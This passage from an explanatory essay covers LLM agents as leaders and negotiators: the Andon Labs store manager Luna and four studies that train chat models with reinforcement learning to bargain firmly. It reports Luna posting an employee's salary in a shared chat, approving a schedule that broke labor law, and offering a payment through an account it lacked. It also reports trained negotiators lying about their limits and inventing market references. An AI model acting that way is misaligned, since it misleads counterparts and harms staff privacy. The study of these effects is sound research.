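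A team can also develop a leader without anyone appointing one. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) compared human rescue teams with simulated ones. The human teams had carried out their mission in the video game Minecraft, where one member moved victims, one treated them and one cleared obstacles. Almutairi and colleagues ran 20 simulations with agents in the same roles, then gave the agents a questionnaire adapted from the one the people had answered.

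The agents rated their teams lower than people did on all six aspects of teamwork, with the largest gaps in coordination and emergent leadership. These are self-ratings, so the agents may have led one another more or less than their answers suggest. Almutairi and colleagues had also set up half of the simulated teams to have little trust in one another. Leadership may not have mattered much in this kind of task, since in a separate simulation, agents who couldn't communicate rescued everyone about as quickly as agents who could.

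### A store manager named Luna

Andon Labs, which helped run Project Vend, has also put AI agents in charge of people. Luna has managed Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, since April 2026, and Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Luna had $100,000 and instructions to open a profitable store. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, and Andon Labs later moved it to newer Claude models.

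Luna had authority over daily work. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in its own name, Luna describes changing employees' schedules and approving stock orders without asking a human. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna also held about 20 interviews for the first jobs and rejected applicants, including physics and computer science students, because they had no retail experience.

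It was much less firm with people who already worked for it. Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off that they received, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). One employee asked to attend a friend's graduation the next day, when nobody else could cover the shift. The employee offered to drop the request, but Luna insisted that they go, and the shop stayed closed for the day. Mona offered one applicant more pay than they had asked for and agreed when new baristas asked for a raise before their first day.

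Another employee asked Luna for permission to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna asked a few questions and approved it. Local labor law doesn't allow seven days of work in a row, according to Huxiu, and the humans at Andon Labs had to step in. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes an employee who forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her pay. Luna immediately offered to send it through Venmo, where it had no account. The employee who opens the shop each morning called Luna "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had".

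Kindness doesn't explain all of Luna's behavior, though. Luna also messaged staff late at night and on weekends, and posted one employee's salary in a chat channel that others could read. A manager trying only to please its staff would have done neither. Some of Luna's leniency may also have come from not thinking through the consequences, such as an empty shop.

The cost of the leniency is also unclear. The store's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Entrepreneur gives a loss of $62,000, possibly by mistaking the balance for the loss. Rent is $7,500 a month, which would explain nearly all of the decline if the store pays it from this account.

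All of this evidence comes from two small businesses run by one company, which has an interest in publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the store except to market Andon Labs. No human manager ran a similar shop for comparison, and some of the 26 requests may have been ones any reasonable manager would approve. Luna's power over its staff was also limited, because Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

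### The first firing

Luna's one reported firing came after a good deal of human help. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but then forgotten about it. After months of this, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the store's policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.

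Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. It proposed to "part ways" only after Andon Labs asked it to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. According to Huxiu, the researchers had also told Luna that a formal warning had already been given, and Luna wanted to end the employment respectfully. Human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna was gentle in tone but firm in its decision, the opposite of most of what Seymour Cash did.

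Accounts of the earlier months conflict. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* reports that Luna had given the employee several warnings and offered extra training. Huxiu reports that Luna's staff arrived late 27 times and that Luna gave no formal warning. Both can be true only if Luna's warnings were informal. Entrepreneur's account makes even informal warnings unlikely, since it says Luna only ever responded to lateness with some version of "no worries".

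Luna was slow to enforce the policy partly because it had forgotten it. Its later decision to fire the employee isn't clear evidence of firmness, because it had been asked twice whether the employee was really a good fit, which hints at the answer. A model that goes along with whoever is talking to it would follow that hint, just as it would approve a day off. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models and found that most would also have fired the employee. If the replays included the same questions, those firings could also reflect either firmness or compliance. A better test would give the model the policy and the attendance record without any question about the employee's future.

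Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna was no stricter when it ran on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, while it was using that model, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late and then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna told them "no stress, get here safe" and recorded the incident as "no issue". The same model had been far more ruthless with suppliers and rivals in Andon Labs' simulations.

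## Training a model to hold its position

In four studies from 2026, researchers gave chat models further training, which changes the model itself, as an instruction to be tough does not. They mostly had the models bargain thousands of times and rewarded them for the deals they got. In three of the studies, the models became harder bargainers, and sometimes also more polite. In the fourth, training on example negotiations made the models firm, but training with rewards then reversed this.

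### Rewarding the price

Reinforcement learning on deal outcomes scores the model on the deal it reaches, rather than on human ratings as in preference optimization. The model bargains with an opponent, a program computes a reward from the final price, and a training update makes the moves from high-reward negotiations more likely.

Three of the four studies use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model plays the same negotiation several times and each attempt is scored relative to the others. In an invented example with four attempts, a buyer who can pay up to 100 faces a seller who will accept 60. The reward is the buyer's share of the 40 surplus, or 0 if the negotiation fails.

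| Opening offer | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Pays 96 | 0.1 | −0.65 |
| 80 | Pays 88 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50 | Pays 68 | 0.8 | +1.62 |
| 30 | Seller walks out | 0 | −0.97 |

The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the third attempt's advantage is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.31, or about 1.62. The update raises the probability of everything the buyer wrote in the third attempt and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the first and fourth. The second attempt has no effect because its reward equals the average.

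Training gives every word in the third attempt the same credit, without singling out the opening offer of 50 as the clever part. If the buyer wrote a false "I can't go above 68," that gets the same credit too. Over thousands of negotiations, the moves that tend to come with good prices become common.

The method also can't reward a move the model never tries. If all four attempts had opened at 90 and ended at 96, every advantage would be 0 and the buyer would learn nothing.

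### A buyer that stopped overpaying

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. Training took 60 updates, each based on 512 negotiations.

Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget, even though its prompt already included an instruction to spend as little as possible. In one case, it was negotiating for a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. Its budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. It offered $50, then said $56 was its maximum and paid that. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne at that price, which gave it 79% of the surplus.

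The buyer improved unevenly. Its opening offers dropped during the first 12 updates, and by about the 20th they were so low that the seller often refused to deal. The buyer then opened slightly higher and closed more deals. From the 30th update on, it lowered its opening offers again but still closed about 90% of deals. The paper attributes this last phase to better persuasion but reports no test of the same offers without the accompanying messages. The seller never changed during training, so the buyer may instead have learned what that seller would accept.

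The table compares the buyer before and after training, against three sellers.

| Seller | Deal rate | Offered more than its budget | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy, no special style | 73% → 92% | 10.35% → 0.10% | 0.01 → 0.77 |
| Same model, told to be unyielding | 0.78% → 40.04% | 36.72% → 1.17% | −0.37 → 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, not used in training | 61% → 75% | 32.4% → 0% | −0.27 → 0.41 |

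The untrained buyer's deal rate with the unyielding seller was terrible in large part because it conceded too much. In more than a third of those negotiations, it offered more money than it had, which ended the talks and counted as a failure. The jump in deals after training therefore doesn't mean that the buyer learned to give in.

The trained buyer also got its deals without paying its full budget. Its average reward of 0.117 covers all negotiations, and failed ones earn nothing or less, so the 40% that succeeded must have brought it at least 29% of the surplus on average. (The paper gives its share of the surplus in completed deals as 13%, but that figure doesn't fit the reward and seems to include the failures.) The buyer had taken 84% of the surplus from the ordinary seller, so it did concede more here, but a good negotiator would also adjust to a more stubborn opponent.

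### What examples added and what rewards added

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, from Microsoft Research, applied a training recipe called SocialRL to a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. The six tasks include haggling over second-hand goods, dividing camping supplies and scheduling meetings. The reinforcement learning method, PPO, compares each result with a second model's prediction of the reward instead of with other attempts.

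The paper's "base" model was the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the 30B buyer also started as an Instruct model. So in both studies, "before training" means before negotiation training but after assistant training.

For second-hand goods, reinforcement learning alone failed because the model almost never tried a low opening offer, so the researchers first had to fine-tune it on example negotiations. One item had a list price of $275, and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The dollar figures below show what the average offers across all items would be for this item.

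| Buyer of second-hand goods | Starting chat model | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer | $212 | $129 | $111 |
| Opened below its own target | 3% | 71% | 78% |
| Average fourth offer | $239 | $205 | $210 |
| Messages with firm language | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Messages with polite language | 53% | 15% | 51% |

The buyer learned to open low from the examples, which account for most of the change in its offers. Reinforcement learning lowered its opening offer a little more and slowed its next few concessions. It also added nearly all of the firm language, such as "final offer". The paper gives the final share of messages with such language as 23% in one place and 13% in another.

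In negotiations over camping supplies, the starting model conceded too much in 17.3% of games. Training it only on examples raised that rate to 29.4%, while training it only with rewards lowered it to 13.6%. The decrease is modest, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Training with rewards also increased the share of messages with polite language from 16% to 59%, and the share with firm language from 1% to 11%.

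In a similar game with books, hats and balls, the rewarded version earned more points than the starting model, though both used firm language in 2% of their messages. The rewarded version had learned to stop giving away its most valuable items after a refusal.

### When rewards made the models softer

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* found the roles reversed. It fine-tuned Qwen3 chat models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with GRPO against GPT-4.1.

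| Measure | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: possible deals closed with GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 8B buyer: surplus share in deals with GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B seller: impossible deals accepted at a loss from o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation made the models selective. They took roughly twice as much of the surplus as before in the deals they made, and the 14B seller turned down half of the deals it could have had. Reinforcement learning then restored the 14B seller's deal rate and returned the models' shares of the surplus to about their original level.

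The paper attributes this reversal to the reward. A model got no points for surplus whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so it had little reason to refuse a bad price. That explains the 8B seller's impossible deals well, but it can't fully explain the rest, because the 30B buyer also earned nothing for a failed negotiation and yet became much firmer with training.

The 14B seller may have been too stubborn after imitation. The fine-tuned sellers averaged no more than 68% of the surplus in any price range, so at a deal rate of 49%, the 14B seller would have earned at most 34% of all the surplus available. After reinforcement learning, it was less firm but earned more, taking 40% of the surplus in 99% of cases, or about 40% overall.

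The 8B buyer doesn't fit this account, because its share halved and the paper's figures show no increase in its deal rate to make up for that. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the reward came from issuing valid commands and making consistent offers, so the training may have improved those while making the buyer worse at negotiating price.

### Sellers from 2 to 31 billion parameters

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 chat model as sellers. The contracts had seven to ten terms, and the two sides valued some of them differently. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and lost 0.3 if the negotiation failed. Even the worst contract was therefore better than none, which should have encouraged the sellers to give in.

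The sellers became more demanding anyway. The table shows their average scores against two buyers they had not negotiated with in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model.

| Size | Before training | Low learning rate, 104 updates | Triple learning rate, 56 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
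| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the low rate, the smallest model seemed unable to learn and the larger ones gained more. Every size improved at triple that rate, and the 4.5B model gained the most after only about 7,200 practice negotiations. The effect of size is uncertain because each version was trained only once and the two smaller models have a different design from the larger ones.

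Before training, the 31B seller named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. At the triple rate, it did so almost every time, and those terms would have given it a score of 0.757 if the buyer had agreed at once. It then conceded about 0.135 of that score, and still reached a deal in every negotiation.

In the 31B seller's deals, the buyer's loss equaled 93% of the seller's gain at the low rate but only 48% at the triple rate, because the two sides also found more trades that benefited both (log-rolling). A rise in a trained negotiator's payoff can therefore reflect better log-rolling as well as firmness.

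### New opponents and new tasks

Models that learned to hold firm against one opponent often did well against others. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained 30B buyer earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, although it closed fewer deals (75% compared with 91%). In the bilateral-trade experiments, fine-tuning raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini from 11% to 36%, but later reinforcement learning removed the gain.

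An average over several opponents can hide a failure against one of them, though. Tabacof and Joglekar also trained their smallest seller at ten times the low rate. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is related to the GPT models it had practiced with, but didn't improve against Claude Sonnet 5. In failed negotiations, this seller typically repeated the same refusal in all twelve of its turns. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate".

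Transfer between tasks was less consistent. In the SocialRL experiments, training on second-hand goods raised the model's score in another price-haggling task from 0.17 to 0.49. But training on that second task left the model's average score on the remaining five tasks almost unchanged, and training on scheduling lowered its score for second-hand goods from 0.32 to 0.17. These results suggest that the training did not simply remove a general tendency to please, which should have made the model firmer in every task.

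### Bluffs that the reward paid for

The 30B buyer offered $30 for the cologne and added, "I can go no higher," though it had another $26 to spend. The reward depended on the price and the budget, so a successful lie counted as much as a successful honest argument. The paper has no count of lies before and after training, so it's unclear whether they became more common.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training either the buyer or the seller for its own profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, although nothing in the reward favored deception. The messages stayed bland while the offers went past the point where the other side should have walked away. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior didn't prevent this.

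Zhu and colleagues found that lying was linked to slightly larger shares, which may help explain this. In the same negotiations, the side with the better reputation tended to get slightly less. These are correlations, but a reward based only on the deal gives a model no incentive to protect its reputation.

Imitation can also teach a model to lie. In the SocialRL study, the buyer cited market prices or comparable items in 4% of its messages before SFT and 30% after. It had no information about other items, and the researchers acknowledge that it invented some of these references.

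Some of the improvement came from the model withholding information without lying. In the other price-haggling task, the starting model revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and after reinforcement learning it almost never did. Liu found the same costly habit in agents acting for users. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains for discretion more directly, with a reward that depends on what a fixed opponent model can infer from the conversation. A developer could also subtract points for belief misalignment, the measure of how far a speaker leads a listener from the truth.

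### Does a cure reveal the cause?

All four studies started with chat models, so they show that assistant training doesn't make softness permanent. Tens of thousands of practice negotiations, or fewer, largely removed it in many of these models. But this success doesn't show that assistant training made the models soft, because the practice could also have removed softness that had another cause.

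Lack of practice explains the results at least as well as an agreeable personality does, since the model that divided camping supplies improved with practice while becoming more polite. Improvements also carried over unevenly between tasks, which looks more like learning particular skills than losing an agreeable personality.

Part of the skill the 4B model lacked was foresight. It could often work out what its opponent wanted, but it predicted the opponent's next move correctly only about 54% of the time. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports that fine-tuning on ordinary examples raised the model's average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.500, while fine-tuning on examples that also stated the opponent's preferences and likely reply raised it to 0.546. Prompting the model to write such predictions without fine-tuning it lowered the score to 0.353.

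A direct test of whether assistant training makes a model soft would be to give a base model and its chat version the same negotiation training. If it does, the base model should start out firmer or need less training to become firm. None of the four studies tried this, and base models' trouble with formats and roles would complicate the comparison.

Tabacof and Joglekar suggest that reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability among strategies that a model already has. If so, their sellers could still bargain firmly after assistant training, and reinforcement learning just made them do so more often. But the 4B buyer of second-hand goods opened below its target only 3% of the time and needed examples before rewards could help. Assistant training may have suppressed low offers, or the model may never have made them often. Measuring the raw Qwen3 model's opening offers would help settle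 this, but the SocialRL paper reports results only for the chat version.
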